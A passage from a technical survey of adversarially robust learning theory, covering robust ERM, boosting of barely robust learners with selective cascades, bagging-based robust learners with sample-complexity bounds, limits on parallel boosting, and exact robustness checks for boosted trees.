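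First, RERM finds the largest part S′ of the sample on which some classifier in H has zero robust error. In the first section's example of four points on a line, with a perturbation radius of 0.15, every cut fails on at least one point. A cut at 0.5 is robust at every point except the one at 0.45, so RERM can set that point aside and use the other three as S′.

Next, the realizable learner serves as a weak learner on S′. Let M be the number of examples it needs to reach a robust error of 1/3 with probability at least 2/3. For every weighting of S′, there is some selection of M examples on which the learner returns a classifier with a weighted robust error of at most 1/3. This is condition A, so α-Boost produces a vote with zero robust error on S′ within 1 + 48 ln m rounds.

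Boosting over pairs uses condition B to build a robust majority vote that meets condition A. Boosting over examples then combines several such votes, and the final classifier is their majority vote.

This classifier can fail only on the examples set aside. Since S′ is as large as possible, the best classifier in H makes exactly that many robust mistakes, so the vote does at least as well on the sample. A version of the compression argument that allows some errors on the sample then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

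robust error ≤ lowest robust error in H + 2√( ( MT ln m + ln(2/δ) ) / m )

where T = 1 + 48 ln m and m is at least 2MT. To come within ε of the best classifier, the learner needs a number of examples of the order of (M/ε²) log²(M/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε². Halving ε now roughly quadruples the number of examples, compared with doubling it in the realizable setting. With M = 100 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 810 million examples, compared with 13 million for α-Boost in the realizable example above.

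### Whether present training methods meet the conditions

The main objection to this theory is that real training methods may not meet either condition, especially after reweighting. In 2022, *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* gave the highest robust accuracy under the maximum norm as about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet. On ImageNet, training therefore fell short of condition A even before any reweighting. (A correct majority is still sufficient when there are more than two labels, although Abernethy, Awasthi and Kale (2021) developed a separate multiclass framework.)

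On CIFAR-10, robustness on 66% of the images is enough for the first round, but later rounds are harder. AdaBoost's update would give half of the weight to the 34% of images on which the first network was not robust. If the second network is robust on exactly the same images as the first, its weighted robust error is one half, and boosting makes no progress. If there is an image on which none of the method's networks is robust, the weights can concentrate on that image until condition A fails.

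Condition B could still hold in that case if the networks fail on different perturbations of the image. The twelve networks that Goodfellow and colleagues combined mostly failed on the same ones. But those networks all trained on the same data, while boosting would train each new network on the perturbations that had fooled the earlier ones.

Robust overfitting is another problem, because a large network trained on the whole sample can become robust on nearly all of it. This meets condition A on the sample but leaves few mistakes for later rounds to correct. The compression bound is also useless, because the network depends on every training example. A practical test therefore has to measure robust error on reweighted data that the network has not seen.

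Condition A is also hard to verify. An attack gives only a lower bound on the robust error, so α-Boost may accept a classifier whose true robust error is well above 1/3. Condition B depends only on ordinary error on a list of perturbed inputs, which is easy to measure if the list is short.

One reply to the objection is that, by the 2019 proof, exact RERM guarantees condition B for every class of finite VC dimension in the realizable setting. The open question is then how closely adversarial training approximates RERM, including on the small subsets that the proof uses. Montasser's paper on bagging describes adversarial training as a heuristic version of RERM, but that gives no guarantee for any particular network.

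In the realizable setting, bagging avoids part of the difficulty because it runs RERM only on random subsamples, never on data reweighted towards the hardest cases. It still needs RERM to find a classifier with zero robust error on each subsample. In the agnostic setting, the 2026 method runs α-Boost with the bagged vote as its weak learner, so it does reweight the data.

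## Boosting a learner that is robust on only a small part of the data

α-Boost works only if its weak learner is robust on more than half of the data. In 2020, *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* left open whether boosting could turn weakly robust classifiers into a robust one. *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, by Blum, Montasser, Shakhnarovich and Zhang, showed that robustness on 10% of the data, or on any other fixed share, can be enough. In exchange, the learner must have a very low clean error and must withstand perturbations about twice as large as those that the final classifier will face.

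### Robustness at twice the radius

Let V(x) be the set of inputs that share a perturbation with x:

V(x) = { x′ : some z lies in both U(x) and U(x′) }

If U(x) is a ball of radius r, then V(x) is a ball of radius 2r, because two balls of radius r overlap when their centres are at most 2r apart. On CIFAR-10, if U(x) allows changes of up to 8/255, V(x) allows changes of up to 16/255.

A barely robust learner with parameters β and e returns, with high probability, a classifier h that satisfies

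P[ h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in V(x) ] ≥ β

P[ h(x) ≠ y ] ≤ e

It must do this for every distribution on which the true labelling has zero robust error at radius r. The first condition requires only that the answer stays constant, so a classifier that always answers +1 meets it with β = 1. The limit on the clean error rules out such a classifier unless nearly all the labels are +1.

The larger radius matters because the classifier receives the perturbed input z and never sees the original x. All it can tell from z is that x lies within r of it. Blum and colleagues therefore turn h into a selective classifier G, which may abstain:

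G(z) = the label that h gives to every input within r of z, if h gives them all the same label; otherwise G abstains

Two facts follow for any z in U(x):

- If G answers at z, its answer is h(x), because x is one of the inputs within r of z.
- If h is constant on V(x), G always answers, because every input within r of z is within 2r of x.

The adversary can therefore make G abstain on some inputs, but can never make it give a label other than h(x).

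### β-RoBoost, round by round

The algorithm, β-RoBoost, removes examples from the training data instead of reweighting them. For a target robust error of ε, it works as follows.

1. Train the learner on m examples to get h₁.
2. Draw fresh examples and keep only those where every classifier so far changes its answer within 2r. Continue until there are m of them.
3. Train the learner on these leftover examples to get the next classifier.
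4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to T rounds in total. Stop early if finding m leftover examples takes more than about 4m/ε draws, because they then probably make up less than ε/2 of the data.
5. To classify a new input z, go through the selective versions of h₁, h₂ and so on in order, and output the first answer that any of them gives.

The final classifier is a cascade, in which one member decides each answer, whereas AdaBoost and α-Boost take a vote.

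The first section's four inputs on a line illustrate the cascade with r = 0.1. The inputs 0.2 and 0.45 are labelled −1, and 0.7 and 0.9 are labelled +1. Suppose h₁ outputs +1 for values of at least 0.49 and −1 otherwise. Like the first section's cut at 0.5, it has zero clean error but a robust error of one in four. At the doubled radius of 0.2, h₁ is constant around every input except 0.45. The second round therefore trains on that input alone, and the learner may return a classifier h₂ that always outputs −1.

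In the cascade, h₁ answers −1 below 0.39 and +1 from 0.59 upwards. In between, it abstains and h₂ answers −1, so the cascade switches from −1 to +1 at 0.59. The adversary can move 0.45 up only to 0.55 and 0.7 down only to 0.6, so the robust error is now zero. On its own, h₂ is wrong on half of the data, but in the cascade h₁ answers those inputs first.

### The bound on the robust error

The cascade can fail in two ways. Every member may abstain, or a member may answer with the wrong label.

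Each round removes at least a fraction β of the remaining data, so at most a fraction (1 − β)^T of the original data remains after T rounds. The bound counts every remaining point as an error.

A member can give a wrong answer only if it misclassifies the original input x, since its answer always equals h(x). In round t, such inputs make up at most a share e of the leftover data, which is itself at most (1 − β)^(t−1) of all the data. Adding up the rounds gives

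e + e(1 − β) + e(1 − β)² + … ≤ e/β

The two parts together give

robust error of the cascade ≤ e/β + (1 − β)^T

Blum and colleagues allow ε/2 for each part, which requires a clean error of e = βε/2 and T = ln(2/ε)/β rounds. The number of examples is then at most 4T/ε times the number the base learner needs for one call. For a target robust error of 0.1:

| Share of data on which the learner is robust (β) | Rounds | Highest clean error per round | Examples, as a multiple of the base learner's |
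|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 2.5% | 240 |
| 0.1 | 30 | 0.5% | 1,200 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 0.05% | 12,000 |

With β = 0.1, the bound is 0.05 for wrong answers plus 0.042 for abstentions.

The late rounds use the most data. When only 5% of the data is left over, finding one leftover example takes about 20 draws, and the analysis allows 40. The figure of 1,200 assumes 40 draws per example in all 30 rounds. But the leftover share falls by at least a tenth in every round, so earlier rounds need fewer draws. Adding up the rounds from last to first gives a total of at most 40 + 36 + 32.4 + …, or about 400 times the base learner's sample.

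### Why a robust learner already meets the condition

Blum and colleagues prove that barely robust learning at radius 2r is no harder than the algorithm's goal of robust learning at radius r. They convert any learner that reaches robust error ε at radius r, with ε below 1/4, into a barely robust learner at radius 2r.

Suppose ĥ has a robust error of at most ε. The conversion builds a classifier g₊ that outputs +1 within 2r of any input where ĥ robustly outputs +1, and −1 everywhere else. So g₊ is constant within 2r of each of those robust +1 inputs. It outputs −1 wherever ĥ robustly outputs −1. If such an input lay within 2r of a robust +1 input, the two would share a perturbation, and ĥ would have to assign it both labels. Therefore g₊ and ĥ agree wherever ĥ is robust, and the clean error of g₊ is at most 2ε.

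A corresponding classifier g₋ does the same for the label −1. At least half of the inputs on which ĥ is robust have the same label, so the learner checks some fresh examples and picks the classifier for the more common label. This gives β = (1 − ε)/2, or 0.475 for a robust error of 0.05.

The conversion cannot guarantee robustness on much more than half of the data. In the four-point example, a cut at 0.66 is robust at the doubled radius of 0.2 for both inputs labelled −1. No cut can be robust at that radius for both 0.45 and 0.7, which are only 0.25 apart. With k labels, the guaranteed share falls to (1 − ε)/k, or just under a tenth for ten classes.

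Together with β-RoBoost, this result shows that a class is robustly learnable at radius r exactly when it is barely robustly learnable at radius 2r.

### A counterexample at the original radius

The previous section mentioned a class on which boosting cannot improve a learner that is robust on half of the data at the original radius. Blum and colleagues define this class on infinitely many columns of inputs, each with a top, a middle and a bottom. Every classifier in the class labels all the tops +1 and all the bottoms −1, and the class contains a classifier for every possible labeling of the middles. The adversary can move a top or a bottom to the middle of its column.

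Because the true classifier has zero robust error, the data in each column must lie at the end whose label matches the middle's. For example, if the true label of a middle is +1, that column has data only at the top. To be robust, a learner must label every middle correctly.

A learner that ignores the training data can choose these labels by coin toss. Its clean error is zero because it labels every top and bottom correctly, and on average it is robust on half of the data. No learner can do much better if the data are spread over 100 times as many columns as there are training examples, because at least 99% of the columns then contain no training examples. The learner can only guess the middles of those columns, so its average robust error is at least 49.5%.

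The doubled perturbation set rules out the coin-tossing learner. The top and bottom of a column share the middle as a perturbation, so V(x) contains the whole column. A classifier that is constant on V(x) must therefore give both ends the same label. In a column the learner has not seen, this label is wrong half the time.

### How low the clean error must be

When β-RoBoost runs alone, a lower target robust error requires a lower clean error in every round. Blum and colleagues avoid this by adding a second layer of boosting. They use β-RoBoost only to reach a robust error of 1/3, which makes it a suitable weak learner for α-Boost. α-Boost then lowers the robust error to any target. With this second layer, the clean error has to be at most β/6, whatever the target. The total number of examples grows roughly as 1/(βε), apart from logarithmic factors and the number of examples the base learner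 needs.

This method takes a lot of computation. With β = 0.1, each run of β-RoBoost takes up to 18 rounds, with a clean error of at most 1.7% in each. On a sample of a million examples, α-Boost needs about 664 such runs, so the base learner is trained up to nearly 12,000 times. The final classifier is a majority vote over about 664 cascades.

Blum and colleagues asked whether the clean error has to shrink with β, and in particular whether a learner with a clean error of 1/3 can always lead to a robust error of 1/3. Montasser still listed the question as open in 2023, but a variation on the column example answers it for small β.

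Suppose a learner gives all three inputs in each column it has seen that column's correct label. It picks 60% of the other columns at random and gives each a single label by coin toss. In the remaining columns, it labels the top +1 and the bottom −1. With enough training examples, it is robust at the doubled radius on at least about 60% of the data, and its clean error is at most about 30%. This learner meets the condition in the question, but no learner can guarantee a robust error below one half on this class. The same construction works for any β below 2/3.

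More generally, the construction shows that a clean error slightly above β/2 is too high. An error below β/2 by a fixed proportion is enough, because e/β is then below one half. With enough rounds, the robust error of the cascade also falls below one half, and α-Boost can reduce it further. The cut-off is therefore β/2, three times the limit that Blum and colleagues use.

### Unlabelled data and smaller radii

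β-URoBoost, a variant of the algorithm, needs labels only at the start. It trains one classifier on labelled data, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and runs β-RoBoost on the result. With β = 0.1 and a target robust error of 0.1, the first classifier may have a clean error of at most 0.25%. The labelled sample only has to be large enough for one call to the learner, while the unlabelled sample is about 1,200 times as large.

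The learner also has to tolerate some wrong labels, which may be concentrated in the data that is hardest to classify. In late rounds, when only a twentieth of the data remains, an overall clean error of 0.25% could mean wrong labels on 5% of the remaining examples.

Another variant halves the radius after each round. The cascade then protects some inputs at the full radius and others at half or a quarter of that radius. This could be useful if the learner cannot keep making progress at the full radius.

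### Experiments with linear classifiers

The first version of *Boosting Barely Robust Learners* had no experiments. The version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, tests two rounds of β-RoBoost with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes with a flat boundary. The datasets are two moons, which consists of artificial points in two interlocking crescents, and MNIST, with the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The table gives robust accuracies against perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

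| Dataset | Radius | Single SVM | β-RoBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moons | 0.1 | 84.78% | 89.86% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 0.5 | 73.9% | 80.05% |
| MNIST, odd or even | 1.0 | 48.1% | 70.12% |

The result at radius 1.0 is the most relevant. A single SVM is robust on less than half of the data at that radius, so α-Boost would not apply directly. However, the published code for this experiment appears to count too few errors. If h₁ misclassifies an input that lies within r of its boundary, the adversary can push the input further to the wrong side until h₁ gives the wrong label without abstaining. The code passes these inputs on to h₂ instead of counting them as errors.

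The boosted accuracy may therefore be too high, by at most the clean error of the first SVM, which the paper does not give. If the experiments in the other two rows used the same code, correcting for this could more easily eliminate their gains of 5 or 6 percentage points than the gain of 22 points.

The experiments also avoid the hardest practical problem, which is determining whether an input is close enough to the boundary that the cascade should abstain. They use linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives this distance.

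### Certificates and wrong answers in a cascade

With neural networks, every answer needs a certificate that the network is constant within r of z. A prediction with β = 0.1 may need 30 certificates, one for each member. Certification methods for neural networks often fail to certify robust inputs, which makes members abstain more often and lowers the effective β. An attack cannot replace the certificate, because if it misses a nearby point where the network's answer changes, a member may output a label other than h(x), and the bound no longer holds.

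Blum and colleagues reply that efficient robust learning is hard to imagine without efficient certification, because otherwise a learner cannot compute its robust error. Adversarial training is a partial counterexample, since it improves robustness without certificates. The objection still applies to β-RoBoost, which uses certificates to make every prediction and to select the leftover examples.

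A cascade can be easy to attack even when its members' certificates are valid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied earlier cascades of certified neural networks, which treated an answer as certified if any member could certify it. Suppose the first member misclassifies x but cannot certify its answer there, and the second member gives the correct, certified answer. The adversary may be able to move x to a nearby point where the first member certifies the wrong label, which the cascade then outputs.

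Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this principle and tested it on cascades for MNIST and CIFAR-10. One cascade classified 97% of the test set correctly and certified those predictions as robust, but its accuracy under attack was as low as 11%. The cascades were almost always less accurate under attack than their best single member was guaranteed to be.

They say the cascade of Blum and colleagues has the same flaw. The bound for β-RoBoost still holds, because it limits the average robust error and already includes these mistakes in the term e/β. But a member's certificate guarantees nothing about the cascade's answer on a particular input. The members also need a very low clean error, because the attack exploits inputs that an earlier member misclassifies. It also exploits inputs that reach the last member, which in those cascades answers without a certificate.

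### Whether real learners can keep making progress

Adversarially trained networks have a much higher clean error than required. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had a clean error of about 13%. For this to be at most β/6, the network would have to be robust on at least 78% of the data at the doubled radius, and α-Boost would then work without β-RoBoost. Even the looser limit of β/2 would require robustness on more than 26% of the data at that radius.

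The learner must also meet both conditions again on the leftover data, which contains only the inputs on which every earlier classifier failed. If the learner can never be robust at the doubled radius on a certain tenth of the data, the leftover share never falls below 10%. If the learner reuses a fixed training set, the data left to train on also shrinks each round. With 50,000 images and β = 0.1, about 6,100 remain after 20 rounds, and robust training tends to need more data than ordinary training.

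As a direct test, Blum and colleagues suggest training a network adversarially at twice the target radius, keeping the images on which it is not robust, training again, and checking whether the leftover set keeps shrinking with each round. They did not run this test on neural networks. Montasser repeated the suggestion in 2023 alongside the same SVM experiments.

The assumption that some classifier has zero robust error is easier to defend. Blum and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet lie a noticeable distance apart. That distance has to exceed 2r, where r is the perturbation radius, because two closer examples with different labels can be perturbed into the same input, which no classifier can label correctly for both. In their own experiments, they only made the radius smaller than the smallest distance between classes, which does not guarantee a distance above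 2r.

The NeurIPS version points out that the equivalence extends to the agnostic setting through the 2019 reduction from the agnostic to the realizable setting. However, the reduction first sets aside as few examples as possible, and there is no known efficient way to do this by calling a barely robust learner. In 2023, Montasser still listed an efficient agnostic algorithm as an open problem, along with a suitable definition of a barely robust learner for that setting.

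## Whether boosting is needed: votes over independently trained classifiers

The 2019 robust learner of Montasser and colleagues both reweights data and takes a vote, so its success does not show which step makes the final classifier robust. In two 2026 preprints, Montasser (August) and Hanneke and Shaeiri (September) use a vote without reweighting. They run RERM on random subsamples and output the majority vote. In the realizable setting, this simpler method needs far fewer examples than the bound for the boosting learner.

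### Why independent runs rarely share a mistake

A vote over many runs of RERM fails on an input only if one perturbation fools at least half of the runs. Montasser proves that this is rare, even when each run has high robust error.

Suppose that each run trains on its own sample of m examples. Before drawing any samples, fix a rule φ that assigns to each input x one perturbation φ(x) in U(x). RERM is right at φ(x) for every training example, because it is right on the whole perturbation set. If the adversary had to follow φ, the problem would therefore be ordinary learning with a class of VC dimension at most d. Ordinary learning theory then gives

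E[ (share of runs that err at φ(x))² ] ≤ c · d/m

for some constant c. This holds for every fixed rule, including the one that picks, for each x, the perturbation that fools the largest share of runs. That rule depends on the data distribution and on RERM, but not on any particular sample, so it counts as fixed in advance. By Markov's inequality, the probability that some perturbation of a new input fools at least half of the runs is at most 4cd/m.

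The argument does not work for a single run. The worst perturbation for one classifier depends on its training sample, so no rule fixed in advance can identify it.

A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser uses bagging to imitate independent ones. Each run works as follows.

1. Choose a length t at random between m/4 and m − 1, and keep only the first t training examples.
2. Draw t examples from these at random, with replacement.
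3. Run RERM on the examples drawn.

The final classifier is the majority vote over all the runs. The number of runs is proportional to d* + log(1/δ), and with probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error ≤ C ( d + log(1/δ) ) / m

Varying the length t turns a bound that holds on average over training samples into one that holds with high probability.

### Keeping each example with probability one half

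Hanneke and Shaeiri's method, binomial bagging, instead creates each subsample by keeping each training example independently with probability 1/2, then runs RERM on the examples kept. The exact version runs RERM on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples and takes a majority vote.

RERM makes no robust mistake on an example it has kept, so a classifier that fails on three training examples can come only from the one eighth of subsets that omit all three. A classifier that fails on ten can come from fewer than one in a thousand subsets. H may contain bad classifiers, but no single one can dominate the vote.

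Different bad classifiers could still fail at the same perturbation. To rule this out, Hanneke and Shaeiri count leave-one-out errors, which are examples where the vote trained on the other m − 1 examples makes a robust mistake. They prove that at most 60d of the m examples are leave-one-out errors whenever some classifier in H has zero robust error on the sample.

Let q be the number of examples that fail. For each failing example i, pick one perturbation zᵢ at which the vote trained without that example is wrong. The proof has two steps.

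The first step shows that many subsets make many errors. Half of all subsets omit example i, and at least half of these produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. So at least a quarter of all subsets are wrong at zᵢ, and the average subset is wrong at no fewer than q/4 of the q chosen perturbations. Let g be the share of subsets that are wrong at q/5 or more of them. These subsets make at most q errors each and the rest make fewer than q/5, so

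q/4 ≤ g·q + (1 − g)·q/5

This gives g ≥ 1/16.

The second step shows that a pattern with many errors cannot come from many subsets. Since H has VC dimension d, its classifiers can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers on the q perturbations, when q is at least d. Here e is the constant 2.718. At least one pattern with q/5 or more errors must therefore come from a share of at least 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets. But every subset that produces this pattern must omit each example where the pattern has an error, and at most a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets omit that many given examples. Comparing the two shares gives

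2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq/d)^d

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only as a power of q, so q cannot be large. With d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610. For any d, the inequality fails whenever q is at least 60d.

### From left-out examples to new data

Suppose the learner draws m + 1 examples and leaves one out at random. The left-out example is a fresh test for the vote trained on the other m, so that vote's expected robust error is at most 60d/(m + 1). For half-planes, where d = 3, this bound is about 1.8% with 10,000 examples.

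To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, Hanneke and Shaeiri build a separate vote on the first t examples for every t from about m/4 to m − 1, and output the majority of these votes. In the realizable setting, the number of examples needed for a robust error of ε is then of the order of

( d + log(1/δ) ) / ε

This matches Montasser's bound. In general, no learner can improve on it by more than a constant factor, because learning without an adversary already needs this many examples.

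Running RERM on every subset is feasible only for tiny samples, so Hanneke and Shaeiri also give a version that draws subsets at random. For each value of t, this version needs a number of runs proportional to d* + log(m/δ), and with 10,000 examples there are about 7,500 values of t. Montasser's method takes much less computation because it picks a single random length for each run, so its number of runs does not depend on m.

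The new bound also removes factors found in the bounds for earlier methods, such as the log k for a single run of RERM, which is about 8,700 in the CIFAR-10 example. However, the output of bagging is improper.

Another line of work had avoided large sample bounds by allowing some tolerance. The adversary can move inputs by up to r, but the learner competes only with the best classifier at a larger radius, (1 + c)r. The best earlier bound, according to Montasser, grew roughly as

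d ( log d + n log(1 + 1/c) ) / ε

where n is the number of input coordinates. For 3,072 coordinates and c = 0.1, the term n log(1 + 1/c) is about 7,400. The new bound has no such term and needs no tolerance.

For some classes, a single classifier can replace the vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number, the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite list of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with the list's majority wherever less than a 1/k share of the list disagrees with it. If k is finite, a proper learner needs on the order of (kd log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples. The class that no proper learner can learn robustly has no finite projection number. Almost all of its classifiers agree at each private perturbation, but no member of the class agrees with the majority at all of them.

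### Why about d* runs are necessary

Montasser notes that in ordinary learning, a majority vote over three independently trained classifiers achieves the best possible rate. Robust learning can require many more classifiers. For every d and every sample size m, he constructs a problem with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls to RERM has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however it combines the returned classifiers.

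The smallest case has d = 1 and d* = 3. At any perturbed input, at most one classifier in the class gives the wrong label. One classifier, the target, is never wrong on the data, while each of the others can be fooled on nearly every example. The class is so large that many classifiers still have zero robust error on m examples, so two calls to RERM are unlikely to return the target.

Suppose the two calls return f₁ and f₂. The adversary can use an input u where only f₁ is wrong, or an input v where only f₂ is wrong:

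| Input | Correct label | f₁ | f₂ | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| v | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Each of the two returned classifiers gives the same answer at u as at v, although the correct labels differ. Montasser arranges the inputs at random, so the learner has no other way to tell u from v and is wrong about half the time. A third classifier would distinguish them. A vote among any three different classifiers is always right, because at most one of them errs at any input.

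For larger d, up to 2^d − 1 classifiers can be wrong at the same input. With d* − 1 = 2(2^d − 1) returned classifiers, the adversary can again find two inputs with opposite labels at which the returned classifiers give identical predictions. For d = 10, even 2,046 calls may not be enough. The average robust error in the construction is above 49%.

The class in the theorem depends on m, so the theorem does not describe one fixed problem that stays hard as the sample grows. The theorem also assumes that the learner can access the class only through RERM. A learner with direct access to the classifiers in the example above could vote over any three of them without calling RERM.

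### When no classifier is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, Montasser still uses boosting. He applies the 2019 reduction, with the bagged vote as the weak learner for α-Boost. The bagged vote reaches a robust error of 1/3 from a number of examples proportional to d, where the 2019 learner needed roughly d·d*. The robust error of the final classifier exceeds the best in H by at most a constant times

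√( ( d log² m + log(1/δ) ) / m )

Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid reweighting here too. They use the share of classifiers that answer +1 as a score, and learn the threshold at which the final answer switches to +1. With a fixed threshold of one half, the error could be up to twice the average error of the individual classifiers, as with the majority votes over mixtures described earlier.

Learning the threshold avoids this doubling. Suppose an input has the label +1 and the adversary can push its score down to 0.7. The 30% of possible thresholds that lie above 0.7 then give a robust mistake. Averaged over all thresholds, the robust error therefore equals the average share of wrong votes at the worst perturbation. At least one threshold does no worse than this average, and a held-out third of the sample is enough to find a good one.

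The average share of wrong votes is itself close to the best robust error in H. On the examples that a run keeps, RERM makes no more robust mistakes than the best classifier in H would. On the omitted examples, it may make more, but the VC dimension limits the difference between the two groups. With R* for the lowest robust error in H, the final guarantee is

robust error ≤ R* + C ( √( R* (d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m )

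The excess over R* shrinks as R* does. With d = 10, δ = 0.01, 10,000 examples and C set to 1 for illustration, the excess is about 2.1 percentage points when R* is 25% and about 0.5 points when R* is 1%. In the worst case, coming within ε of the best classifier takes on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, again the same as in ordinary learning.

The table compares the three learners, leaving out constant factors. The rows on RERM calls and parallel running refer to the realizable setting.

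| | Montasser and colleagues (2019) | Montasser (2026) | Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Boosting over a pool of RERM classifiers | Bagging | Binomial bagging |
| Examples, realizable | (d·d*/ε) log(d·d*/ε) + log(1/δ)/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε |
| Examples, agnostic | d·d*/ε², with extra logarithms | d/ε², with extra logarithms | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| RERM calls | m^d | d* + log(1/δ) | 2^m exactly, or m(d* + log(m/δ)) with random subsets |
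| Parallel running | RERM calls only; the boosting rounds are sequential | All runs | All runs |

In the earlier example with d = 10, the new bounds replace the factor d·d* = 20,470 with 10. Bagging also reduces computation. In the half-plane example, it replaces about 166 million RERM calls with a constant times (d* + log(1/δ)), where the sum in parentheses is about 7 at δ = 0.01.

### How far boosting can run in parallel

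The 2019 learner is only partly sequential, although both preprints describe it as sequential and present parallel running as an advantage over it. It fixes its subsets before boosting starts, so it could run RERM on all of them at once. Only the later rounds, which choose classifiers from the finished pool, have to follow one another. The learner's main problem is the number of RERM calls it makes.

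Boosting in general is hard to parallelize because its rounds are sequential. AdaBoost calls a weak learner once per round for about ln m / γ² rounds, where m is the number of training examples and γ is the weak learner's edge. In *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting*, Karbasi and Larsen (2023) studied algorithms that can make many calls in parallel in each round. They proved that, for small γ, an algorithm with comparable accuracy and far fewer than ln m / γ rounds needs exponentially many calls per round. With γ = 0.1 and 1,000 examples, ignoring constants, ln m / γ² is about 690 rounds and ln m / γ is about 69.

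To prove this, they design a weak learner whose answers reveal as little as possible. In the first round, its classifiers give correct labels outside a hidden set, which contains about a fraction 1 − γ of the inputs, and random labels inside it. Each later round uses a smaller hidden set within the previous one. With γ = 0.1, the labels of about 12% of the inputs are still hidden after 20 rounds. Extra calls in the same round help little unless there are exponentially many, because the classifiers they return all have the same hidden set.

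Karbasi and Larsen also show that one round is enough if the number of calls can be exponential in d ln m / γ². Their method trains on a huge number of small samples in parallel and then chooses among the results, much like the 2019 robust learner.

Later work narrowed the gap between these extremes. *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* (2024) proves that even slight parallelization requires exponentially many calls per round, and gives an algorithm with fewer rounds that uses bagging. *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) improves this algorithm. In each round, the improved version draws many subsamples from the current weights, trains the weak learner on all of them in parallel, and then performs R boosting steps using only the returned classifiers. This divides the number of rounds by R, but the number of calls per round grows as exp(O(dR)). If the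 constant in the exponent is 1 and d = 5, two steps per round take about 22,000 calls and three take about 3.3 million. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound.

These limits do not apply to bagged RERM, because RERM has to be right on the whole perturbation set of every example it receives, and the counting proof depends on this property. A weak learner only has to be right slightly more than half the time, so it can keep returning classifiers with the same errors until the weights change. A vote over independent runs of an arbitrary weak learner has no guarantee like the one for bagged RERM. Reweighting is unnecessary with an RERM oracle, but it can still be essential when the learner is only slightly better than chance.

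### From exact RERM to adversarial training

Bagging ordinary classifiers would not give the same guarantee. Ordinary training makes a classifier correct on the unperturbed example, but the proofs require it to be correct on every perturbation of each example it keeps. The failures shared by Goodfellow and colleagues' twelve networks therefore do not contradict the theorem.

Adversarial training comes closer to RERM but may leave some robust mistakes on the training examples. The agnostic argument of Hanneke and Shaeiri appears to cover this case. Suppose each run outputs a member of H with a true robust error of at most τ on the examples it keeps. The same comparison between kept and omitted examples then limits the average share of wrong votes to about τ plus a constant times √(d/m), and the majority vote's robust error is at most twice that. With τ = 5%, this is about 10% plus a constant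 times √(d/m). However, τ has to count every robust mistake, including those that the training attack does not find.

The larger obstacle is the size of d. If a network can fit every labelling of 50,000 training images, its VC dimension is at least 50,000 by definition. With m = 50,000, the bound 60d/m is then at least 60, which is useless as a limit on a probability. The theorems still explain how voting can repair RERM, but they give no numerical guarantee for such a network.

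The guarantees also hold for the worst distribution, not just the particular ones that networks are used on. Bagging does not remove the need for extra examples in the Gaussian model. The number of examples needed for a particular class and perturbation set can be much smaller than the general bound.

Neither preprint includes experiments, and as of early October 2026 there appears to be no published reply or experimental test. Montasser discloses that he used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several of the ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved the realizable bound independently by a different argument, so an error in that result is less likely. Only Montasser's proof supports the lower bound on RERM calls.

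Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting over adversarially trained networks in this way would reduce robust overfitting. Each network would be trained on only about half of the images, which could make it less robust on its own, a loss the vote would have to make up for. A fair test would also compare this method with a vote over networks trained on all the images from different random starting points, to separate the effect of subsampling from that of voting.

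## Boosted stumps and trees with guaranteed robustness

For boosted stumps, a computer can calculate the exact robust error on a test set, often in less than a second. For boosted trees, it can calculate an upper bound that is usually close to the exact value. Exact values and tight upper bounds are hard to get for neural networks, where attacks give only a lower bound on the robust error and certification methods often fail to certify robust inputs.

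A decision tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, with a range for each coordinate, and under the maximum norm U(x) is also a box. The worst case for a single tree is therefore the worst output among the leaves whose boxes overlap U(x). A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, so 16 checks are enough. The layers of a neural network mix all the coordinates, so there is no such short list of boxes to check.

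### Why many trees are harder to check than one

Most boosted trees in use today come from gradient boosting. Each tree outputs a number instead of a vote, and the sign of the total determines the predicted class. Training adds trees one at a time, each fitted to reduce the loss of the total so far. XGBoost and LightGBM are popular implementations.

The worst perturbation for one tree may be harmless for another, so checking each tree separately does not give the worst total. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that even finding an input with a positive total is NP-complete. Their proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for a set of variables so that every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C", holds.

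In the proof, each variable becomes a feature, with values above 0.5 standing for "true". Each of the k clauses becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause holds and −k if it does not. The total is k if all the clauses hold and at most (k − 1) − k = −1 if any clause fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the logic problem.

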